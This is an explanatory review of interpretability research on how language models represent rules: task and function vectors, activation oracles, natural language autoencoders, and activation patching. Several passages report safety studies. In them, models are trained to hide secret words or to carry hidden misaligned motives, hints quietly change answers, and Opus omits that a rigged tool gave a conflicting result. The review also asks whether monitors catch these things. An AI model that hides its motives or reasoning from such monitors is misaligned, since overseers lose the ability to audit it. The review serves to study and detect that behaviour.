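In *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) found that the vector often stayed close to its random starting point. Fixing it at random values or zeros made little difference to the network's performance. The network can therefore ignore the vector and adapt its weights instead.

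They changed the procedure so that the initial learning had to happen in the vector. They first froze the network and trained only the vector, and could then freeze the vector and train the network to improve its answers.

Researchers made puzzles with 15 known rules to test whether the new vectors reflected those rules. Each rule applies up to two operations to a single coloured cell: moving it left, moving it up, growing it into a cross or growing it in all directions. The researchers trained a linear probe on one task vector per rule, then used it to identify the rules of 150 new tasks. They also probed for the 16 concepts of ConceptARC.

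| Probe accuracy | Guessing | Everything trained together | Vector trained first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known rules | 6.7% | 11.3% | 100% |
| 16 ConceptARC concepts | 6.2% | 21.3% | 60.6% |

The original method's score of 11.3% is low partly because the researchers trained the probe on vectors from the network's main training, while the original test-time method produces vectors in quite a different region. When they trained the probe on vectors from the same test-time method, the original method's score rose to 39.2% and the new method's stayed at 100%. The 39.2% is the fairer baseline, and the improvement over it is still large.

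The perfect score shows that tasks with the same rule got similar vectors, but not that these vectors have any meaningful structure. If someone shuffled the names of the 15 rules, the probe would still score 100%, because it only has to separate 15 groups.

A set of 121 rules that move a cell up to five places horizontally and up to five vertically provides better evidence of structure. The probe had to estimate the two distances. With the fairer way of training the probe, its root-mean-square error was 0.44 cells for the new method and 1.27 for the original. The vectors formed an almost regular grid that matched the moves, so similar moves had similar vectors.

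None of these tests involved a new kind of rule. The network had already trained on an example of each of the 15 rules and 121 moves. For ConceptARC, it had trained on the tasks whose vectors the researchers probed, though they tested the probe on tasks left out of the probe's training.

### What the task vector can do alone

Deliège and colleagues also tested the network on ARC-AGI-1's 400 public evaluation tasks, some of which have rules unlike those in its training. When they trained only the vector, which is less than 0.01% of the model's parameters, the network solved 17.2% of the tasks within two attempts. For these tasks, the network could apparently carry out the rule already and needed only a vector that selected it. Some of the solved tasks may have been familiar, since the researchers found an evaluation task that exactly duplicated a training task.

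Training the network afterwards raised the score to 55.2%, compared with 53.8% for the original method. So vectors that reflected the rules far better led to only slightly more correct answers, and most of the solved puzzles still required changes to the weights.

The researchers then trained the network on only some of the 121 moves and tested which others it could solve with a new vector. With 33 well-spread training moves, it solved almost all the rest. It generally succeeded when at least two training moves shared the new move's horizontal distance and at least two shared its vertical distance. This is interpolation, because the network was recombining distances it had already learned.

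A network that had learned to move a cell one place and three places to the right could not extrapolate to moving it four, and the researchers found no vector that made it do so. A network trained on horizontal and vertical moves only separately could not combine them either.

In another experiment, the network trained on moves and colour changes separately, then had to do both at once. Training only the vector solved none of these combined tasks. But for 82.8% of them, the two training vectors most similar to the new one were those for the correct move and the correct colour change, out of 57 possibilities. Deliège and colleagues conclude that the vector captured the rule but the network could not carry it out.

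This is a plausible case of inducing a rule without applying it, but there may be a simpler explanation. Training searches for the vector that best fits the demonstrations. If no vector fits them fully, the closest fit may be a compromise between the right move and the right colour change. Such a vector would resemble both parts without representing the instruction to do them together.

When the researchers trained everything together, the network solved about 99.95% of the combined tasks, but probes could decode almost nothing about the two parts from its vectors. A tester who probed only the vectors would have missed a solution stored in the weights.

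### Vectors from examples in a prompt

Language models seem to encode a task's rule in something like a task vector when they read examples in a prompt, although they have no place set aside for it. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced the last query, here "Corn", with an unrelated one and copied the middle-layer activation at the final arrow. They then gave the model only a new query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's activation with the copied one.

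The copied vector contains no information about the new query, so it can't contain the answer. If θ is the vector and x the query, the model's answer has the form

answer = f(x; θ)

where the examples determine θ and the rest of the network applies it to x. This corresponds closely to rule induction followed by rule application. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. With neither the examples nor the vector, they reached only 10% to 20%.

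In one experiment similar to the first-or-largest task, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of choosing the last item in a list, but inserted a vector taken from examples of choosing the first. The model chose the first item 78% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because the vector changed which rule the model followed.

However, a tester can't tell what the rule is from the vector alone. A vector from the examples (7, 2, 5) → 7 and (9, 4, 1) → 9 should lead the model to use whichever rule it had found, and the tester would still need to try (3, 8, 6) to find out which. Alternatively, the tester could make one vector from examples that allow only "first number" and another from examples that allow only "largest number", and see which is more like the vector from the ambiguous examples. This would work only if the vectors depend mainly on the rule,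 not on how the prompt presents it.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found some evidence that they do. They gave models prompts with the example answers shuffled, then replaced one attention head's output at a time with its average output from normal prompts. The heads that did most to restore the right answer form the set H, and the *function vector* for task t is the sum of their average outputs:

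v(t) = sum over heads h in H of (average output of h on task t)

When the prompt contained only a query, adding this vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. The effect was weaker but still clear across 20 other prompt layouts, where accuracy rose from 6.2% to 40.0%.

### The same rule in another format

A larger change of format, from open questions to multiple choice, gives a different result. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that function vectors for the same task were very different in the two formats, while those for finding an antonym and for naming a category were much alike when both tasks used multiple choice. Their follow-up, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), tested seven tasks on four models and found that function vectors for the same task were nearly orthogonal across the two formats,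 meaning that they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

They also looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar across different formats of the same task, and added these outputs together to make a *concept vector*. In all four models, none of the five best heads for concept vectors were among the five best for function vectors.

They compared the vectors on prompts that mixed antonym examples with translations into French. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the effect of adding an antonym vector, in percentage points.

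| Format the vector came from | Function vector: token that rose most | Concept vector: rise in "sweet" |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | +49 |
| Open questions in French | Start of a French word, +31 | +54 |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 | +35 |

The function vectors included instructions about the language and format of the answer. The concept vectors promoted the English antonym in every case, but they depended on the prompt to introduce the task. In the earlier study, when the prompt contained only a query, the 70B model's accuracy was 58% with a function vector added and 2% with a concept vector added.

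So a researcher who decodes "antonym" from the heads that represent it most consistently may be reading heads that don't produce the answer. The earlier study also found cases where the model answered incorrectly even though the concept vector was right. Opiełka and colleagues can't yet say whether one set of heads identifies the task and passes it to the other or the two sets work independently.

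Changes of wording matter less. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 4,032 transfers of function vectors from one wording to another, across 12 tasks, six models and eight wordings per task. On the most successful tasks, such as plurals and antonyms, Llama-3.1-8B's performance typically fell by less than ten percentage points when the wording changed. This is consistent with Opiełka and colleagues' results, because all of Nadaf's prompts asked for an open answer. But instructions may not produce the same representation as examples. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that function vectors from the two kinds of prompt rely on components that only partly overlap.

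Nadaf also found ten cases, out of 72 combinations of task and model, in which adding a vector worked even though applying the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations did not reveal the right answer. A more flexible trained probe could read the answer in five of these cases, but no decoder tried could read it in the other five. Control tasks also exposed six apparent successes on naming an object's colour, where the probes had done well by favouring common colours.

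In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) used a probe to identify, with 100% accuracy, which of eight tasks Llama-3.2-3B was doing from its activation at the last token of the final example. But replacing that activation with one from another task never made the model switch tasks. The probe may have relied on the form of the answers, since some tasks had numbers as answers and others had words in capitals.

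Replacing the activations of all the examples at once made the model switch in 96% of trials for one pair of tasks, but a vector for writing a word in capitals did not transfer at all to writing it in capitals with a full stop. Cheng and Zhang conclude that these activations encode output templates more than abstract rules. Their study is small, and most pairs of tasks transferred poorly, so this may not be true of language models in general.

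Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found a similar difference in Google's Gemma 3 models. A linear probe could identify the task throughout the prompt, but activations that could transfer the task to a new prompt appeared reliably only at certain tokens, such as the colon just before an answer. On two counting tasks, even those activations recovered less than half the accuracy the models had with 32 examples. Li and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need further processing that one vector can't capture.

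A model may have no single representation of a rule that applies across tasks. Opiełka and colleagues (2025) looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next", using both familiar lists, such as weekdays, and arbitrary rows of letters or words. Llama 3.1 70B got 98% right on the familiar lists and 62% on the arbitrary rows, but no attention head represented either concept consistently across the two kinds of list. On letter-string puzzles that asked for the next letter, the model's accuracy fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to zero with a heavily shuffled one. These results are consistent with the model using separate methods for different kinds of list. But the study searched only for linear representations, so the model may encode "next" in a nonlinear form.

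## Language models trained to describe activations

A researcher who trains a probe has to decide beforehand what to look for. A probe for the largest number won't show that a model is using the largest *odd* number. To detect that, someone has to think of the rule and train a probe on activations labelled to match. If a second language model could describe activations in ordinary sentences, it might mention a rule that nobody had listed, and the researcher could then test it with a separating input.

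### Asking questions about an activation

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer the activations came from, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, explain how the activations get in. If h is an activation from the subject model and r is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, an early layer of the oracle replaces r with

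r + (length of r) × h ÷ (length of h)

The oracle receives the direction of h, rescaled to the size of its own activations. The oracle is a copy of the subject model with a small set of extra weights. Karvonen and colleagues trained these weights on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about the instructions the subject had received, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words around the activation.

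In a common test, researchers train a subject model to give hints about a secret word without writing it, then ask the oracle to name the word from the activations. Torrielli and colleagues used 20 possible words, so an oracle without the activations could be right at most 5% of the time. Their four oracles were right 22% to 43% of the time when answering freely.

### Turning an activation into text and back

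A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, needs neither a question nor labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models from two copies of the subject model. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the *reconstructor*, reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. If V(h) is the text written for activation h, and R turns text into an activation, training minimises

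error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − error ÷ (error from always guessing the average activation)

Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a closer reconstruction. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting from that style. In early experiments without this first stage, the verbalizer's text became garbled in some runs even as the reconstructions improved.

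In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Opus wrote any of the second line, the verbalizer described a humorous verse, probably about a rabbit. Opus then ended the second line with "starving rabbit". But the description also included a phrase about wearing a white jacket that it wrongly attributed to the text, and it misidentified the last word of the first line as "rabbit".

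### Descriptions of the step a model used

NLAs have produced useful hypotheses that researchers didn't have to think of first. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before the model wrote any Russian, NLAs repeatedly described the user as really being a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

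The descriptions came closest to naming a step in a calculation on a sum whose answer is 491. The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 and asked Opus to use it, but Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had already worked out 491 and gone back to it. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was active while Opus read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's result. This is only one transcript, and the graph is better evidence for the step than the descriptions are.

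The researchers tested the rabbit description by editing it. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Opus's activation at the line break. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme. However, adding a vector made from text about mice might make any model write "mouse".

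A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus for a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of Opus's activations and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. However, Opus's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

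*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested more directly whether descriptions show what caused an answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. In some cases the hint changed the answer, and in others it pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The prompts look alike in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the model answered without the hint.

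| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that mention the hint | 0 of 465 | 0 of 630 |
| Probe, general-knowledge questions | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Probe, questions on hazardous topics | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The probe figures are the probability that a linear probe ranks a case where the hint mattered above one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The activations contained information about the hint's effect, but the descriptions mentioned only the question, its topic and that the model was about to answer. Denamganaï read descriptions at only one position, chosen because the probe did best there on Qwen, so the hint might appear in descriptions of other positions.

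None of these experiments involved a model that had just worked out a rule from examples, so they don't show whether an NLA's description would include the rule in a grid puzzle.

### Accurate themes, unreliable details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details. For instance, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

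Details matter when a tester needs to tell similar rules apart. Denamganaï tested this with short accounts of real conversations. For each true account, a language model wrote up to eight rivals that changed one or two claims, and a second model had to pick the true one. It read either the NLA's description or the conversation itself. Since the wording alone can give away the answer, Denamganaï repeated the test with evidence from the wrong conversation and computed

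gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) ÷ (1 − score with wrong evidence)

where the score is the share of rivals that the true account beats. The results for Qwen were:

| Evidence | Score | Score with wrong evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLA description | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% |
| Conversation | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% |

The descriptions produced a gain of 26% for Gemma. An activation oracle did no better, at 19%, but Denamganaï gave it only the general request "Describe this text", which isn't how its developers trained it to work. When the rivals were true accounts of *other* conversations, the model reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.857. The descriptions therefore identified the conversation fairly well but contained little of the detail needed to reject an account that was nearly right. In the toy task, a description could correctly mention choosing a number from a list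 without helping to decide whether the rule was "first" or "largest".

### Whose knowledge is it?

A description can be correct without being based on the activation. Denamganaï reports that Li and colleagues (a different group from the one cited earlier) showed that existing benchmarks for these tools can be solved from the transcript alone. They also found that the describing models often reported their own knowledge instead of the subject model's.

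A study by Blank and colleagues, which Denamganaï also discusses, shows how hard it is to rule this out. A model completing "The chemical symbol for the element with atomic number 26 is" presumably has to get from 26 to iron before it writes "Fe". NLA descriptions included many such intermediate facts. But a language model that read only the prompt also did well, since anyone who knows some chemistry can infer iron from the prompt. Nearly every NLA description in the study also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

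Secret-word tests largely avoid both problems, because the word is in neither the transcript nor the describer's training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used copies of four models, with each copy trained to hide a word. They gave the original model's NLA the difference between the original's activation and the copy's. The descriptions named the word for most of the copies. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the NLA couldn't have guessed the word from the conversation.

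The same researchers added and subtracted activations to form analogies like "king − man + woman", then tested whether the descriptions reflected the result. Descriptions of the combined activation named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted one. This suggests the verbalizer responds to the contents of the vector. The result doesn't show that a model solves analogies this way, because the researchers did the arithmetic themselves.

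A more realistic test is harder to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic had an AI auditor look for the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned Claude Haiku 3.5, without access to the data that had created the motivation. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. However, the researchers had built the NLA from the misaligned model, so it already contained the same hidden information. That may be useful for an audit, but the success rate doesn't show how much of the information came from the activations.

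### Blind spots and misplaced confidence

Training a describer on the model it is meant to inspect can make the describer less accurate. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained describers, called oracles, on the activations of those copies. On models that gave hints freely, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word named it 35% of the time.

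The word could still be decoded from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle had the information but left it out of its answer, possibly because the word was in the background of every training example and never helped the oracle answer correctly. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. Still, an oracle's failure to mention a rule is weak evidence that the rule isn't there.

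Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't help to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues asked it for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer. The last column of the table gives the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Subject model | Right, answering freely | Right, scoring the 20 words | Stated confidence |
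|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% | 0.516 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% | 0.404 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% | 0.531 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle almost always gave a confidence of 100. A better method was to ask the same question twenty times and count how often the most common answer came up. At the default setting, this separated right answers from wrong ones with scores of 0.72 to 0.89.

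Comparing the probabilities of all 20 candidate words worked best and also gave more right answers, but it requires a list of candidates, which these tools were supposed to make unnecessary. Without that list, answers can be too vague to check. Torrielli and colleagues cite a study by Jakkli and colleagues in which about half of the oracles' open-ended answers on safety tasks were too generic.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

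A more basic objection, from Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), is that a good reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out the activation. The text may still be wrong about what the activation does.

Their example is a description in two parts. One part lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The other is a claim about the activation's purpose, that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case deleting the claim doesn't change the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new words shift the reconstructed vector. The score measures how close that vector is to the original activation, not whether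 the claim is true.

The same could happen in the toy task. On (8, 3, 6), the description "a list starting with 8, from which the model takes the largest number" might reconstruct the activation very well even if the model took the first number, because the parts about the list and the 8 are correct.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that people will understand the verbalizer's text correctly. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "first" and "largest" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. Every reconstruction would stay the same, but a person reading the text would infer the wrong rule.

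A complete swap like this is unlikely, since NLAs start from ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which is evidence against a hidden code. But an experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï describes, shows that the score depends little on whether the descriptions are true. They gave one NLA implausible summaries in its first stage of training. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, although a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard NLA's.

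Šekrst and Geld accept that the words matter, since editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed what Opus wrote, but they point out that this evidence came from steering the model and not from the reconstruction score. They also think the steering shows less than it seems to, because adding a vector built from "even is penalized" may work much like adding that sentence to the prompt. If so, the steering wouldn't show that the original activation was a belief about rewards.

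Šekrst and Geld seem right about the score, but we can't tell from their argument how often descriptions of a model's reasoning are wrong. True claims might still tend to give better reconstructions than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this tendency when they deleted claims one at a time, but it was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input.

Šekrst and Geld worry most about hidden motives, where there may be no independent way to check a description. Rules for solving tasks are easier to check. If a description mentions "largest number", the tester can try the input (3, 8, 6), regardless of where the suggestion came from. For claims about purpose, Šekrst and Geld propose editing the claim and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstructed activations are the same, the claim should be marked as unverified. If they differ, the researcher can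 steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. The two also want descriptions to list claims about purpose separately, with the NLA's error rate on claims that people can check.

### The developers' own checks and limits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already treat descriptions as hypotheses. They read them for themes, give more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and look for confirmation from another method, as they did with the attribution graph and the Russian training data. They acknowledge that the verbalizer, as a full language model, could infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that they can't tell which part of an activation led to which claim.

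An NLA can also miss information because it reads only one layer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an NLA trained on layer 24 that named six secret words more reliably when given activations from an earlier layer. A version that read 28 layers at once picked up this early information better.

An NLA also takes a lot of compute to run, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. This makes it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so a tester has to choose which ones to examine and could miss the point where the model settles on its rule.

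Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model carries out.

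## Interventions on internal variables

A researcher can test whether a model uses a quantity, and sometimes which algorithm it uses, by changing the quantity inside the model and observing the effect on the answer. Elazar and colleagues deleted information from BERT that a probe could read, but deletion shows only whether the model gets worse. Researchers learn more if they predict exactly which new answer a change should produce under a given algorithm, then check whether the model gives it.

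The basic technique is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the model on a *source* input and records an activation. They then run the model on a *base* input, replacing the activation at the same layer and position with the recorded one. If the answer changes, something in that activation affects the answer.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare two versions of a movie review that differ in an adjective and a verb. Replacing all the activations in one layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B with those from the other version, a method called patching, has the same effect as replacing the review, because everything the model does later depends on them. Patching only the activations at the adjective, or only those at the verb, in an early layer moved the answer about half as far. Patching therefore helps to locate the information that matters. But one activation contains many pieces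 of information, and patching all of it doesn't show which of them changed the answer.

### A swap in the toy task

Suppose a researcher thinks that a model finds the largest of three numbers in two steps:

m = larger of the first two numbers
answer = larger of m and the third number

Suppose the base input is (4, 2, 3), where m is 4, and the source input is (1, 5, 8), where m is 5. In the base run, the researcher replaces the part of the activation thought to hold m with the same part from the source run. If the researcher is right, the model now compares 5 with 3 and answers 5. An answer of 1 would suggest that this part holds the first number and that the model follows the "first number" rule. An answer of 8 would mean that the swap had copied the source's final answer, and an answer of 4 would mean that it had no effect.

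An answer of 5 supports the largest-number rule, but two other explanations also predict it. A second pair of inputs separates them:

| What the swapped part holds, and how the model uses it | Base (4, 2, 3), source (1, 5, 8) | Base (8, 2, 6), source (1, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger of the first two, compared with the third | 5 | 6 |
| Larger of the first two, given as the answer | 5 | 5 |
| Second number, compared with the other two | 5 | 8 |
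| First number, given as the answer | 1 | 1 |
| The finished answer | 8 | 9 |
| Nothing that affects the answer | 4 | 8 |

Only the two-step algorithm gives 6 on the second pair. The model would not normally give 6 for either input, so this answer would be hard to explain any other way.

The position of the swap matters too. A language model computes each activation from the current token and earlier ones, so a swap at the end of the list can carry over the 8, but a swap at the second number can't because the 8 comes later.

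Unlike a test of answers, a swap can distinguish between algorithms that compute the same rule. A model that compared the last two numbers first would give the same answers on every list, but it would not need to store the larger of the first two.

### Causal abstraction and its score

Atticus Geiger and colleagues call such a swap an *interchange intervention* and have built a theory of explanation around it, *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to parts of the network so that corresponding swaps always lead to the same output. Researchers can rarely try every swap, so they report a score on a sample:

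interchange intervention accuracy = (1/N) × sum over N swaps of [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the same swap]

The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard an algorithm that scores 100% as a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the swaps tested. The score needs a baseline, because if half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, swaps that have no effect still score 50%.

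*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement on outputs also does not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, *constructive* causal abstraction, requires dividing the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for whatever is left over.

### Learning which direction to swap

A network may spread one variable over hundreds of the numbers in an activation. *Distributed alignment search*, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns what to swap. In the simplest version it learns a single direction d of length 1. If h_base and h_source are the two activations, the swap produces

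new activation = h_base + [d · (h_source − h_base)] d

This gives the base activation the source's value along d and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. The search adjusts d, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. For an algorithm with several variables, the search finds a rotation of the whole activation and assigns a block of the rotated coordinates to each variable. Researchers then compute the score on input pairs not used in the search.

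Wu and colleagues applied the search to GPT-2 as it completed sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct continuation is "Mary". Their algorithm first determines whether the repeated name came first or second, then picks the other name. In one middle layer, swapping a single direction of the residual stream gave the algorithm's answer about 70% of the time. The same search on the output of any one attention head in that layer scored 0%, even for two heads that an earlier study had found to be responsible for this information. The two heads together scored less than 20%. Swapping one head at a time would therefore have missed the variable.

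### Which is longer, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, used both behaviour and swaps to compare several explanations of one skill. Models had to say which of two quantities was larger, for example 110 cm or 1.2 m. With r for the numbers and s for the size of the units, the correct answer depends on the sign of

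margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first bracket is about 1.96 and the second is −2, so the margin is about −0.04 and the second length is slightly greater. A model could convert both lengths to a common unit and compare them. It could also use rough cues, such as which number or which unit is larger, but these two cues disagree here.

Qwen3-4B-Base was almost always right when the margin was large, but only 75% to 79% of the time when it was within 0.2 of zero (one quantity at most about 1.6 times the other). Sasaki and colleagues then fitted simple formulas to how strongly the model preferred one answer over the other. The table gives the share of the variation (R²) that each formula accounted for on new comparisons of metric lengths.

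| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Sizes of the number difference and the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

The crudest information predicted the model's preferences best, by a wide margin on close comparisons. Some of this advantage may come from pairs in the same unit, which the task allows, because choosing the larger number is the correct rule for a pair like 110 cm and 120 cm rather than a heuristic.

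The researchers next used distributed alignment search to see which intermediate quantities they could swap. In one version, they took the number difference from one source input and the unit difference from another. For example, "300 cm or 3 m" has a number difference of 2, and "5 mm or 2 m" has a unit difference of −3. The sum is −1, so after both swaps the model should choose the second quantity, whatever the base input was.

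These swaps scored 0.891, averaged over three layers, where chance is 0.5. Swapping the two quantities on a common scale scored 0.808, and swapping all four numbers and unit sizes separately scored 0.777. Every version used the same pairs of inputs. Mixing up which source went with which learned block, or using random blocks, lowered the score to about chance. The same ranking held in other models and with other units.

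However, these swaps don't test whether the model uses a heuristic. The algorithm's answer after each swap depends on the sum of the two differences, which is the exact margin. A model that computed both differences and added them perfectly would score 100% on the swaps and never make a mistake on the task. So the swaps are evidence that the model computes number and unit differences as intermediate steps rather than converting to a common unit, but the only evidence that it uses rough cues is its behaviour.

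Sasaki and colleagues also say that their methods do not identify a unique algorithm or rule out exact computation, and that a model may combine exact computation with another method. Their experiments cover only immediate answers. A version of the model trained for reasoning did convert units in its reasoning trace, writing for instance that 4.597 cm is 45.97 mm.

### How a rule from examples reaches the answer

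The models in that study had learned about units long before the test. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead traced a rule that a model had to infer from its prompt. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters labelled examples of two tasks, judging whether a film review is positive and sorting questions into six types. For each prompt, they made a second one that kept the same examples in the same order but assigned the labels to different classes. A model that relied on the usual meaning of the labels would get the second version wrong.

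The models generally followed the assignment in the prompt. On film reviews, Qwen2.5-7B followed it 84.8% of the time, but only 54.3% of the time when the researchers broke the link between reviews and labels while keeping all the text. The model was therefore using the pairings and not just the list of possible labels.

In one study, researchers calculated how much of each attention head's output came directly from the examples, so that they could replace or shrink that part without changing the rest. Shrinking the contribution of all the examples lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 28.6 percentage points more than doing the same at control positions. The drop was statistically clear in five of the six combinations of model and task.

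Most of this influence came through the labels. When the researchers replaced contributions from one version of the prompt with those from the other, the label positions alone accounted for 91% to 99% of the effect on the model's preferences, and the review or question positions for 2% to 11%. This comparison favours the labels because only they differ between the two prompts. Shrinking the contributions avoids this problem, and it gave a similar but less extreme result. Weakening only the labels reduced the preference for the right answer by 0.49 to 2.09 (in log probability), compared with 0.10 to 0.47 for weakening only the reviews or questions. Chen and colleagues don't report how much accuracy fell when they weakened the labels alone.

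The broken pairings show that the model still depends on the reviews as well as the labels. Earlier layers can bring information about a review to the position of its label, and later steps use the result from there.

The researchers also corrected some wrong answers by amplifying the examples' contribution. Multiplying it by four corrected 12.9% of the wrong answers they tested, and multiplying it by sixteen corrected 22.5%. Random changes of the same size corrected 5.5% and 0%, respectively. In the corrected cases, the model seems to have had the right rule available, but too weakly to determine its answer. From the outputs alone, this failure of rule application would look like a failure of rule induction.

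Assigning labels to known classes is a very simple rule. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yukang Yang and colleagues (2025) studied rules that apply to arbitrary items, such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. They patched the outputs of attention heads and found three stages. Heads in early layers turn each item into a variable, A or B, based on which items are the same. Heads in middle layers predict the next variable in the pattern, and heads in later layers look up the item it stands for. This is good evidence that a language model can apply a rule to variables and not only to familiar words. The finding may not extend to every simple relation, since Opiełka and colleagues found no head that represented "next" consistently across different kinds of list.

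### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

A successful swap doesn't always show how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this with a network that copies its input x through three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit contributes to the output. The first varies with x but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected but *dormant*, meaning it is 0 for every input.

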